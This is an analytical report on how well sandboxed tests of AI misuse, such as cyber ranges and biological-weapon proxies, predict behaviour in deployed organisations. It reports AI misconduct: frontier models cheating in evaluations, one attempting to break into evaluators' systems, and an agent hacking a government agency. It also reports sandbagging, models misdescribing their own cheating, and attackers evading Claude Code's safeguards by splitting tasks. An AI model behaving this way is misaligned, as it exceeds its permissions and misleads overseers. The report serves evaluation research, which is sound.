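# How well controlled tests of AI misuse predict behaviour in live organisations

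## What do controlled misuse tests measure, and what are they meant to predict?

In a controlled test of an AI model, the evaluator sets the task, tools, environment and safeguards, usually in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from real systems. AI developers and public institutes run these tests to find out whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. They also test whether a model that runs as an agent, taking actions on a computer with little supervision, would do harm that nobody asked for. Most of these tests take place before release, but the people who rely on the results usually want to know what will happen once an organisation is using the model.

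Suppose a language model passes a set of controlled misuse tests. It declines to write malware, gives no useful help with questions about pathogens, and fails to break into a simulated company network. A public agency that decides housing claims then takes the ordinary step of connecting the model to its email, its case database and its staff's login credentials. The pass shows only that one version of the model, under one set of conditions, did not do the things the evaluators looked for. How well that result predicts the model's behaviour at the agency depends on which property each test measured and how closely the test resembled the agency's working conditions.

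### Capability, propensity, uplift and safeguards

*Capability* is what a model can do when an evaluator tries to get its best performance. The evaluator might give the model a program with a known security flaw and count how often it exploits the flaw. The count depends on *elicitation*, the prompting, tools, time and extra training that the evaluator uses to get that performance. *Propensity* is how often a model does something without being told to, under given conditions. To measure it, the evaluator might leave a password in a file that the model has to read for another purpose, and count how often the model uses it to log in.

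*Uplift* is how much better a person does with a model than they would with other available tools, so a test of uplift needs human participants. Evaluators might give some volunteers a model and others only a search engine, then compare the laboratory plans each group writes. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a proposal for measuring harmful uplift, safety evaluations rarely measure how much a model adds to the harm people could already do with conventional tools.

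*Safeguards* are the refusal training, the classifiers that screen requests and answers, the access limits and the monitoring meant to prevent an AI system's capabilities from causing harm. Evaluators measure their strength by attacking them. Entrants in one large competition found more than 60,000 exploits against the guardrails of 19 production AI systems, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda discussed by scientists from 13 countries.

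It also matters whether anyone asked for the harm. *Misuse* is harm that a person directs a model to do or help with, as when a clerk in the housing office asks it for the address of a former partner. An *unauthorised action* is a step an agent takes beyond its permissions without anyone asking for the harm, as when it finds a manager's password in an email thread and uses it to close a case faster. During the UN General Assembly in September 2026, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had hacked into an Australian government agency that June. The Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* describes the incident as the first known case of its kind. Refusal training offers little protection against unauthorised actions, because there is no harmful request for the model to refuse.

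A result on one of these properties is weak evidence about the others. A model that exploits a flaw when asked may never look for one unprompted. A model may also refuse every request for malware and still be able to write it, in which case anyone who gets around the refusals has full use of that ability. High scores on expert questions may provide little uplift if novices cannot carry out the answers and experts do not need them.

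Shah, Kartik and Karkar (2026), in *Capability Is Not Propensity*, measured some of this separation directly. They gave seven models ten synthetic local disputes, such as the siting of a shelter or the redesign of a bike lane, and varied what the user wanted. In the full runs, which used two Claude models, both scored at or near the top of the scale when the user wanted a fair compromise. One of them, Claude Haiku, refused or redirected every request for a false consensus. But when the user only pressed for the sharpest framing, with brief caveats and less room for opponents, Haiku's score for enabling manipulation rose from 1.0 to 2.6 on a five-point scale, and its score for preserving dissent fell from 5.0 to 2.8. Across all seven models, the manipulation score rose by an average of 1.17 and the dissent score fell by an average of 1.67.

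Ten invented scenarios, judged mainly by an AI model, cannot establish the size of the effect, and Shah and colleagues call the study a pilot. The argument holds even if the effect is smaller. Two models that both refuse an overt request get the same mark on a refusal test, but they may still differ a great deal when the request looks like ordinary work, as most requests in a housing office do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports more generally that systems with similar capability profiles performed predictably differently because they differed in tendencies such as risk aversion.

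### The system around the model

A *live institutional system* is a model deployed in an organisation, together with its software, permissions, data, users, rules and monitoring. The *harness* is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions and runs it as an agent. A typical sandbox holds some parts of the live system fixed, imitates others and leaves out the rest.

| Part | In the housing office | In a typical sandbox |
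|---|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier may replace it during the contract | Fixed: one named version |
| Harness | The agency's own, or a contractor's | Fixed: often the evaluator's own |
| Permissions | Real staff credentials; some actions are irreversible | Imitated: mock tools and dummy accounts |
| Data | Live case files, and email from strangers | Imitated: synthetic records |
| Users | Staff, claimants, and opponents who adapt | Imitated by scripts, or omitted |
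| Rules | Law, office policy and unwritten custom | Mostly omitted, apart from written instructions |
| Monitoring | Supervisors and logs of uneven quality | The evaluator's own logging; the agency's omitted |

Evaluators have good reasons for these simplifications, since a test on real claimants with a changing model would be neither safe nor repeatable. But behaviour depends on how the parts work together. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points between multiple-choice and open-ended tests. Harnesses that preserved a task's content lowered safety surprisingly little, while those that broke up its structure lowered it by amounts that varied widely across six models. A bare model's score is therefore a poor guide to how the same model will behave inside an agency's harness, and the size of the difference is hard to predict.

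Missing parts affect propensity tests most, because the definition of propensity already includes the conditions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examines this problem from the deploying organisation's perspective. An organisation that controls every agent in its system can build realistic tests of how they behave together. If its agents deal with those of other organisations, whose design it cannot inspect, it has to simulate those agents or arrange joint exercises. In an open environment, test results become outdated as the environment changes. The less a deployer knows about operating conditions, the more it has to rely on evidence about capability. In September 2026, Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, made a related demand for assurance of both the AI and the system around it, as reported in the Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about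 the way AI models are currently trained*.

### From a test result to a claim about live use

*External validity* is the degree to which a result found under test conditions holds under other conditions. Internal validity concerns whether the score reflects the intended ability. The same defect can be a problem of either kind, depending on what the result is used to claim. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gives the example of a limit on the amount of text an agent may process. A tight limit makes the measurement unsound if the claim is about what the model can do. If the claim is only about the model under that limit, the measurement is sound but may not hold in a deployment with a different limit.

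A sandbox result applies to the housing office only if a chain of assumptions holds. In *AI Sandboxes*, Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) sort these assumptions into six kinds and ask evaluators to state each one. They worry that readers will supply the most favourable version of any assumption left unstated. For the agency, the six are roughly as follows.

- Fidelity: the sandbox reproduces the features of live use that matter to the claim. A mock mail server may do for testing whether an agent can draft a reply, and be useless for testing what happens after it sends one.
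- Coverage: the evaluators tried the situations, faults and attackers that the office will meet, rare ones included.
- Observability: the evaluators could see the states and actions that the claim concerns, and they know which ones stayed hidden.
- Containment: known barriers limit the harm if the model misbehaves or the sandbox itself fails. An agent with dummy accounts can do little damage, and the office takes that barrier away when it hands over real credentials.
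- Transfer: there is a reason, with evidence behind it, to expect the result to hold outside the sandbox. Getting the same number on a second run is no such reason, as it shows only that the test is repeatable.
- Governance: someone can audit the evidence, see who approved what, and connect it to the organisation's own handling of risk.

Singh and colleagues then add a rule for combining evidence. They grade finer-grained dimensions of a sandbox as absent, weak, moderate or strong, and let the weakest one decide:

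E(D) = min e(d), where d runs over Rel(D).

Here D is the claim about deployment, Rel(D) is the set of dimensions whose failure alone would invalidate the claim, e(d) is the grade of the evidence on dimension d, and E(D) is the resulting support for the claim. Better evidence on a dimension that is already well supported does not raise E(D).

One of their worked cases is similar to the housing office. An agent completes a high share of tasks in WebArena and ToolSandbox, two test environments with imitation websites and tools, and someone concludes that it can safely act on a user's real accounts. The evidence is strong on observability and reproducibility, but weak on containment, resistance to attack and transfer to tools with irreversible effects. There is no evidence about the consequences of acting on real accounts, so even a high success rate doesn't support the conclusion. It shows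 only that the agent can complete benchmark tasks with sandboxed tools.

The rule is deliberately strict and gives no partial credit. Singh and colleagues did the grading themselves, and they concede that the choice of necessary dimensions is more open to dispute for tool-using agents, where no standard yet applies. An agency can respond by making a smaller claim. For example, fewer assumptions have to hold if the agent may read case files but cannot change them or send anything.

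*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) similarly argues, on statistical grounds, that inferring deployment behaviour from a test requires enough trials to detect the difference in question, test inputs that represent those in deployment, and grounds for thinking that a pass reflects a lasting property of the model rather than skill at passing. The last condition fails if the model recognises the test and behaves differently because of it. Kaur also notes that a harm rate depends on the elicitation method, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling of trials, although people often quote it as a property of the model alone. This dependence is one reason why frequency estimates from tests are poor predictors of frequency in use.

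### The evaluation gap and the two directions of error

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that performance on pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk. Their review, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, had guidance from over 100 experts. They say the gap affects measurements of both capability and propensity, and they attribute it to three limitations.

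Many benchmarks do not measure what they are meant to. A multiple-choice format lets a model reach the right answer by a shortcut, which inflates the score, and some models in experiments have underperformed on tests, a pattern known as sandbagging. Even decent benchmarks predict live behaviour poorly. When researchers tuned language models to sound warm, the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable versions. No set of tests can cover every way a model might fail. For example, putting a harmful request in the past tense got round some models' safety training. Bengio and colleagues drew on evidence published before December 2025, so the models they discuss are no longer current, but newer models do not remove these limitations because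 they come from the method of testing.

Tests can overstate the danger of misuse as well as understate it. Bengio and colleagues observe that tests often seem to overstate a model's practical utility, because real tasks are messier than test tasks. A model that breaks into a tidy simulated network may therefore be less help to a criminal who faces a real one. Tests of propensity can also exaggerate. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) describes how studies of resistance to shutdown reported high rates of sabotage during simple maths tasks, and how follow-up work later attributed much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and sensitivity to the prompt.

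Controlled tests can understate what a model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflow flaws (a common kind of memory error) in the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. With a better harness from another team, Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Evaluators may also use too little computing power. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, reports in *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) that speakers at the workshop raised the problem of evaluations that run on a fraction of the computing power of real deployment.

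The two observations are compatible because overstatement mostly concerns a model's average performance on a realistic job, while understatement mostly concerns the worst it can do in the hands of someone persistent. The worst behaviour that testers find is only a lower bound on the worst possible, which is why the *Singapore Consensus* describes most risk evaluations as biased towards underestimating worst cases. A model's scores can therefore overstate its usefulness to the typical attacker and understate how dangerous it is with the best one. However, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that the limits of testing create uncertainty and do not prove that a hidden capability exists.

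Barnett and Thiergart think this uncertainty is more manageable for misuse than for autonomous misbehaviour. For misuse, the standard is clear: evaluators must be better than attackers at eliciting dangerous abilities. They need to consider only what humans can elicit, and they can have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training or the freedom to train it further for the dangerous task. The standard is less clear for a model that acts on its own aims. It might use abilities that no evaluator discovered, or hide them during the test, and there is no established way to verify how its propensities would affect its behaviour in a new situation.

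The argument is persuasive as a comparison, but it establishes less than it may seem to. Barnett and Thiergart themselves judged that the evaluations of their day did not meet the standard, doubted that evaluators could match a well-resourced state, and noted that the advantage over attackers largely disappears once a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) are public. Two years later, the *Singapore Consensus* still holds that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. The argument also assumes that the attacker's main obstacle is getting the model to cooperate. In the housing office, the misuser may be a clerk, and much of the danger comes from the access the agency has given the model.

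### What the results decide

Developers tie test results to capability thresholds, levels of ability at which their own safety frameworks call for stronger protection. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. One framework in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) tracks whether a model could, without human direction, carry out a long sequence of actions sufficient for a serious cyberattack. One convincing demonstration shows that a model has crossed the threshold, but a failed attempt is much harder to interpret.

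Developers also use test results to make decisions about release. In 2025, several released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They treated an inconclusive result as a reason for caution, and did not need to know exactly what the model would do in use.

The *Singapore Consensus* expects independent evaluations to support procurement, and wants reports to document the system version, environment, task, elicitation procedure, success criteria and assumptions that link observed behaviour to risk. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes that regulators require test results to specify which tasks, tools and model versions they cover, with evidence for each. Without these details, buyers tend to take a good benchmark score to mean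 that an agent is ready for work, a mistake that *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* warns about. The housing agency would be relying on a test of somebody else's harness, with dummy credentials, to support a claim about its own staff accounts.

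## Do simulated networks show what a model could do against a defended organisation?

The housing agency would want to know whether someone could use a model to break into its network. Evaluators have built cyber tests for such questions at several levels of realism. In the simplest, a model answers questions about hacking, and in the most elaborate, it attacks a simulated company. The evidence has become much stronger as the tests have grown more realistic, but even the hardest of the simulated networks described below has no security team.

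### From exam questions to simulated companies

Question sets test what a model knows and whether it will share it. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue that many of the prompts in these sets look nothing like what an attacker would type. One popular set includes a direct request for instructions on making money with ransomware. They wrote 100 prompts of their own, phrased like a programmer's everyday technical questions, and found that leading models usually complied but gave only moderately accurate answers. However, none of their prompts covers getting into a network or moving from one machine to the next once inside.

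In a capture-the-flag task, the model has to find a hidden string of characters, the flag, by exploiting a weakness in a small, self-contained target. The evaluator can easily check whether the string is right. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, grades its tasks from beginner to expert level. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at expert-level tasks 73% of the time. But each task tests one skill in isolation, on a target designed to be breakable.

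Exploit-writing benchmarks test whether a model can write code that takes advantage of flaws in real software. Real programs are messier than puzzles, but their old flaws are public, so a model may have read about them in training. OpenAI was concerned about this with GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, so it built a new version of its ExploitBench test from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. Astra did much better on it than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in the process. But *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the company noze, reports that Astra scored 39% on the new version, down from 100% on the original. Memorisation may not explain the whole drop, since the newer flaws may be harder to exploit.

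A cyber range is a longer test that simulates a network of several machines. The model has to find its way around the network, combine what it learns on different machines and recover from mistakes. Human attackers spend hours, days or weeks on operations of this kind. A model that can perform every step separately may still lose track partway through, and shorter tests would not reveal this.

### The Last Ones

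AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes how evaluators group these into nine milestones so that a run that stalls halfway still earns partial credit. The model repeatedly reasons, issues a command and reads the result. It has a standard set of security-testing tools and can use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. AISI estimates that the work would take a human expert 20 hours, but this figure doesn't come from timing people on the range.

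In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Ten attempts are too few to say how much better the later version is. The later version also finished Cooling Tower, a second range that involves industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had got stuck in the office-computing part of that network, so its failure is weak evidence of how well it could handle industrial equipment.

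AISI says these ranges have no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. Experts also arranged the vulnerabilities into a chain in advance, so a way through certainly exists. AISI concluded from Mythos Preview's success only that the model could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems after someone had gained access to the network. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. AISI's ranges still lacked active defenders, defensive software and penalties for setting off alarms in July 2026, when it reported how open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed on them.

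The missing penalty for alarms matters more in a long attack than in a short one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that every step has the same probability p of passing unnoticed and that the steps are independent. A 32-step attack then goes unnoticed with probability

p³².

If each step has a 98% chance of going unnoticed, the model has about a 52% chance of completing the whole attack undetected. At 95% per step, the chance falls to about 19%, so a model that can complete every step would usually fail against a team that notices one step in twenty and reacts at once. This doesn't show that models are easy to detect. A model with no reason to avoid detection may take the fastest route, and its behaviour in the test then wouldn't reveal how stealthy it could be if it tried.

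Separate tests by Irregular, a security company, offer some evidence on stealth. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra averaged 100% success on individual tasks in simulated network attack, and 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion, however, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. Irregular judged that offensive use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. One tester's comparison of two models cannot establish whether evasion is a lasting weakness, but it suggests that progress on a simulated network without alarms may overstate progress against an organisation that has them.

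### Zero Energy

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports results from a much harder range. The network has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route through it. It belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built the range with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security architecture.

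Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a network with separate corporate, management and research parts. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and each machine runs endpoint protection, software that looks for malicious activity. The models began with a connection to the network but no login credentials. Their only objective was to gain administrative control of the research systems, and they received no hints about how to do it.

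Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, an infrastructure fault having cut short one more, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, while its predecessor needed 42.6 hours and $429. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier ranges. It had also predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. (The five hours in the headline refer to the fastest run.)

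| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy | A well-defended organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Way in | Chain of planted vulnerabilities | None planted | None planted |
| Starting point | Inside the network | Meant to be outside; in effect inside | Usually outside |
| Defensive software | None | Automated endpoint protection | Endpoint protection and other monitoring |
| People who respond | None | None | A security team |
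| Best result | 6 of 10 runs | 12 of 12 runs | Not tested |

Zero Energy thus has one of the three things that The Last Ones lacked, defensive software. But it has no security operations centre (the team that watches an organisation's network) and no person or AI system responding to incidents. AISI also turned off a Windows security feature that helps protect credentials, because it worked badly in the simulation. The network is small, has no real users or legacy systems, and uses none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on.

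The starting position was also easier than AISI intended. A router error let the models reach protected internal systems directly, without first taking over the outward-facing machines. Both Astra models therefore skipped the break-in and started from what AISI calls "a position of assumed compromise". The next version of the test will assess starts from outside and inside the network separately.

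The result is strong evidence that a model can defeat fixed defences from a foothold inside a network, but it doesn't show whether the model could do so while a security team was monitoring the network. A competent team might well notice an intruder experimenting on hardened services for fifteen hours. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, likewise warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or as evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

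Haigh nevertheless thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks by themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also noted the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. That comparison is probably more useful to the housing agency, because if it runs old software and has nobody watching the logs at night, it may be an easier target than Zero Energy, despite what the range leaves out.

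AISI has also tested models on a staging copy of its own systems, where the detection tools and defences exactly match those in production. According to AISI, all the models it used found weaknesses worth patching. This kind of test removes most of the doubt about whether the network is realistic. But finding a weakness worth patching is far from completing an attack, and each organisation would have to repeat the test on its own systems.

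### Cheating and inflated scores

Planted vulnerabilities and absent defenders both make a model look more dangerous than it would be in live use, and so does cheating by the model. In July 2026 AISI examined how often models try to reach the flag by cheating. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that is outside the task's scope or against its explicit rules. An AI monitor read the full record of reasoning and actions from each run, and AISI checked the monitor against examples that people had identified by hand.

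All five models tried to cheat in some runs without being prompted. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Each model had 475 runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some attempts. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others, which AISI takes as a sign that the details of training matter a good deal.

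These figures count attempts, so they don't mean that a tenth of all published successes are false. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated them. Evaluators who skip this review don't have that assurance about their own results.

How misleading a successful shortcut would be depends on what the model did. Some models searched the internet for a solution. Finding one would inflate the score, because nobody has published a solution to the housing agency's network. Others attacked systems that were not the target, including the machine they were running on. This breaks the rules of the test, but the skill could be useful to criminals, who are not bound by those rules. In one run, a configuration error had made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into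 AISI's evaluation systems. That run does not measure how well the model can do the intended task, but it does show what an agent may do when it gets stuck.

Evaluators also have to decide how to score runs in which they catch a model cheating. GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 67 of its 475 runs. Suppose it found the flag in 300 of the other 408, a number invented for this example. Its success rate is 63% if the evaluator counts the 67 runs as failures and 74% if the evaluator drops them. If all 67 produced a flag and the evaluator accepts them, the rate is 77%.

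How an evaluator treats runs in which the model cheated can matter even more for a *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes with a given reliability. Task length is the time a human expert would need. Estimates of long horizons depend on a small number of long tasks, and AISI's cyber suite has only six that take eight hours or more. AISI says cheating significantly affected the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons for software work, and warns that in the worst case cheating can invalidate a result. A time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the evaluator treated the runs in which it cheated.

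Asking a model about its behaviour cannot replace reviewing the record of what it did. When AISI asked models about their behaviour, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was little more help. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of cheating cases, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the unauthorised action in 40%.

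### Why a persistent attacker might do better

Other features of the tests lower the scores. AISI limits each task in its narrower cyber suite to 2.5 million tokens, which keeps results comparable between models but, as AISI acknowledges, understates what they can do. With the limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time, and without it the model also solved the sixth every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the limit. On The Last Ones, performance was still improving at 100 million tokens.

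An attacker can also try again. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, at the first attempt and 99.2% within four. On a range, a model that finishes 3 runs in 10 would finish at least one run in five with probability

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83,

provided that the runs are independent. The calculation is less favourable to the attacker outside the laboratory. A range returns to its original state after every failure, whereas a live organisation may notice the first attempt and close the gap before the second.

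Elicitation could also be improved. AISI runs its narrower tests with a simple harness, and it said the models might do better still on Zero Energy with improved software around them, a larger budget or a person guiding them. The test did not measure uplift, which is how much a human attacker would gain from working with either model. A skilled person could redirect an agent that has spent hours on a dead end, or get the first foothold some other way. Serious misuse may well be most likely to come from a skilled person working with a model, and neither range measures what the two could achieve together.

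AISI therefore called the Zero Energy findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That fairly describes what the models can do on that network. It doesn't apply to their success against defended organisations, which the test could overstate because it had no security team and gave the models a favourable starting position. The net effect of these opposing errors is unknown and probably differs from one organisation to another.

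AISI tested the Astra models with their cyber safeguards switched off. OpenAI says the public versions are protected by trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and later detection and disruption of abuse. A criminal with an ordinary account would therefore get less help than the range results suggest. But open-weight models trail the leading closed models by only four to six months, according to the AISI reporting that Haigh cites, and he expects open models with comparable cyber abilities during 2027. Anyone who downloads one can run it without the developer's classifiers or account monitoring. The tests without safeguards therefore overstate what the public can do with Astra today, but they are a reasonable warning of what attackers may have within a year.

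### Attackers' choices and the harm they cause

Lukošiūtė and Swanda of Cisco Systems argued in February 2025 that even a perfect measurement of a model's cyber capability would not measure risk. A conventional risk assessment identifies a hazard, estimates how often it will occur and estimates the consequences. A benchmark identifies the hazard and helps estimate its frequency by measuring how reliably the model can do the task. It does not measure whether attackers will want to use the model or how much damage they would do with it.

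In their framework, attackers are more likely to adopt a model if it cuts their costs, lets them attack many targets at once, reduces the expertise they need or helps them avoid detection. The damage then depends on who adopts the model and whether it makes new kinds of attack possible or lets people who previously lacked the skills carry out attacks.

Their main example was phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money. Studies had shown that language models could write convincing phishing emails, and they seemed to meet most of the conditions for adoption. But this ability made little difference to the number of attacks. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing reports in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. An industry group saw a sudden fall that year, which it attributed to the closure of a service offering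 free domain names. If losing free domain names reduced phishing that much, the difficulty of writing emails was probably not what had limited the number of attacks.

The phishing example is a good warning against testing the wrong task, but the evidence is limited. Counts of reported phishing are weak evidence of whether individual messages became more effective, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda conceded that attackers might just be adopting the technology gradually. They also applied their framework to chat assistants that answer an attacker's technical questions and rated that risk as moderate, but an agent that carries out the attack itself is a different hazard.

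In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign by a group that it called GTG-1002 and believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state. By Anthropic's account, the group used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to attack about thirty organisations and got into a small number of them. The model did 80 to 90% of the work, while people made a few important decisions. The operators got around its safeguards by posing as a security firm and dividing the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Errors in Claude's output hindered them, including credentials that did not work and public information described as secret. Anthropic published little that would allow outsiders to check its figures.

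Earlier tests had implied only part of this. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, within the 2.5-million-token limit. No model finished The Last Ones until the following April. But the operators did not need a model that could manage 20 hours of work alone. A model with a short time horizon was already useful to them because they could divide the work into short tasks and supply the judgement in between. The tests had measured the component skills reasonably well but not how people would combine them, so someone who treated the results as a forecast might have wrongly concluded that a model was a long way from doing most of the work in a real intrusion.

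Claude's errors suggest a difference in the other direction. On a range, the evaluator can confirm whether a model has reached its goal, so a false claim of success earns no credit and wastes nobody's time. The GTG-1002 operators had to verify Claude's claims themselves, which takes time and reduces the advantage of automation.

The campaign supports Lukošiūtė and Swanda's framework better than it supports their reassurance about impact. An agent that carries out most of the work lets a small group attack many organisations at once. Lukošiūtė and Swanda had named this as one of the incentives, and the group that acted on it was capable. Their doubts about whether attackers would use these abilities have since become harder to sustain. By December 2026, The Jakarta Post had listed separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department.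 Engadget describes the British case as an AI-powered hack that took some of the Department for Work and Pensions' online services down for days. It is unclear from labels such as "AI-assisted" how much of the work a model did, so these attacks cannot be used to tell which test would have predicted them.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda also wanted evaluations to include economic measures, and AISI now reports what a successful run costs. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, so computing costs are unlikely to deter an attacker who can obtain a comparable model without safeguards.

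## Do chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests show how much a model would help in practice?

Evaluators can let a model complete an attack on a cyber range, but they cannot build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon to see whether a model helps. Doing so would be a serious crime, and even a partial attempt could leave behind materials or instructions that somebody might steal. Evaluators therefore test performance on safer proxy tasks and infer the risk from the results. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* notes that performance on a safe task does not always predict performance on the dangerous one, and that ethics and security rule out running the dangerous one to check.

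It suggests describing tasks along several dimensions, measuring how similar they are, and testing whether results on a proxy predict results on similar safe tasks. For example, a proxy might have to explain more than a quarter of the variation in results on similar tasks (an out-of-sample R² above 0.25) before anyone applied its findings more widely. This would improve on current practice, but the standard is modest, and going from safe tasks to a weapon would still require extrapolation.

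### What each stand-in leaves out

To cause mass harm, an attacker needs a workable plan, the right materials and equipment, the practical skill to carry the plan out, and enough time to finish before anyone notices. If these were independent, the chance of success would be

P = P(plan) × P(materials) × P(practical work) × P(not caught in time).

If a model triples the chance of a workable plan and changes nothing else, P also triples, but it is still very small if the attacker has almost no way of getting the materials. In reality the factors are linked, since an attacker who makes more mistakes needs more material and time and is more likely to attract attention. The formula still shows how little of the problem any one test covers.

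| Stand-in | What evaluators measure | What they leave unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | Whether the model answers correctly | Whether a person could use the answer, and everything after that |
| Expert red-teaming | Specialists' ratings of the model's help | What the same specialists could do without it; whether the plan would work |
| Planning trials | Written plans by volunteers with and without a model | Hands-on skill, access to materials, detection |
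| Laboratory trials | Practical work on harmless materials | Getting materials, setting up a laboratory, detection |

Models now do very well on knowledge questions. Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical problems in virology, according to Anthropic's June 2026 system card (the document a developer publishes about a new model). Human experts averaged 0.221. But the people who wrote the questions knew which details mattered and included them, while a novice whose experiment has failed may not know which to mention.

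In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and judge what they get. The experts who tested Claude Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic in 2026 used a scale from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights that a world-leading expert might offer. To use the scale, they had to imagine what help would be available without the model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* objects that red-teaming usually ends when harmful content appears, before anyone finds out whether a person could act on it.

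A planning trial includes a comparison group. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven developers, lists such a trial only for Anthropic. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with only the internet and others also with a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The trial therefore measures uplift only in writing plans. Written work can also gain or lose marks for reasons unrelated to danger. On one automated planning task, Mythos 5 scored slightly below its predecessor, which Anthropic attributed to shorter answers that skipped small steps the rubric rewarded, rather than to a loss of capability.

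### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

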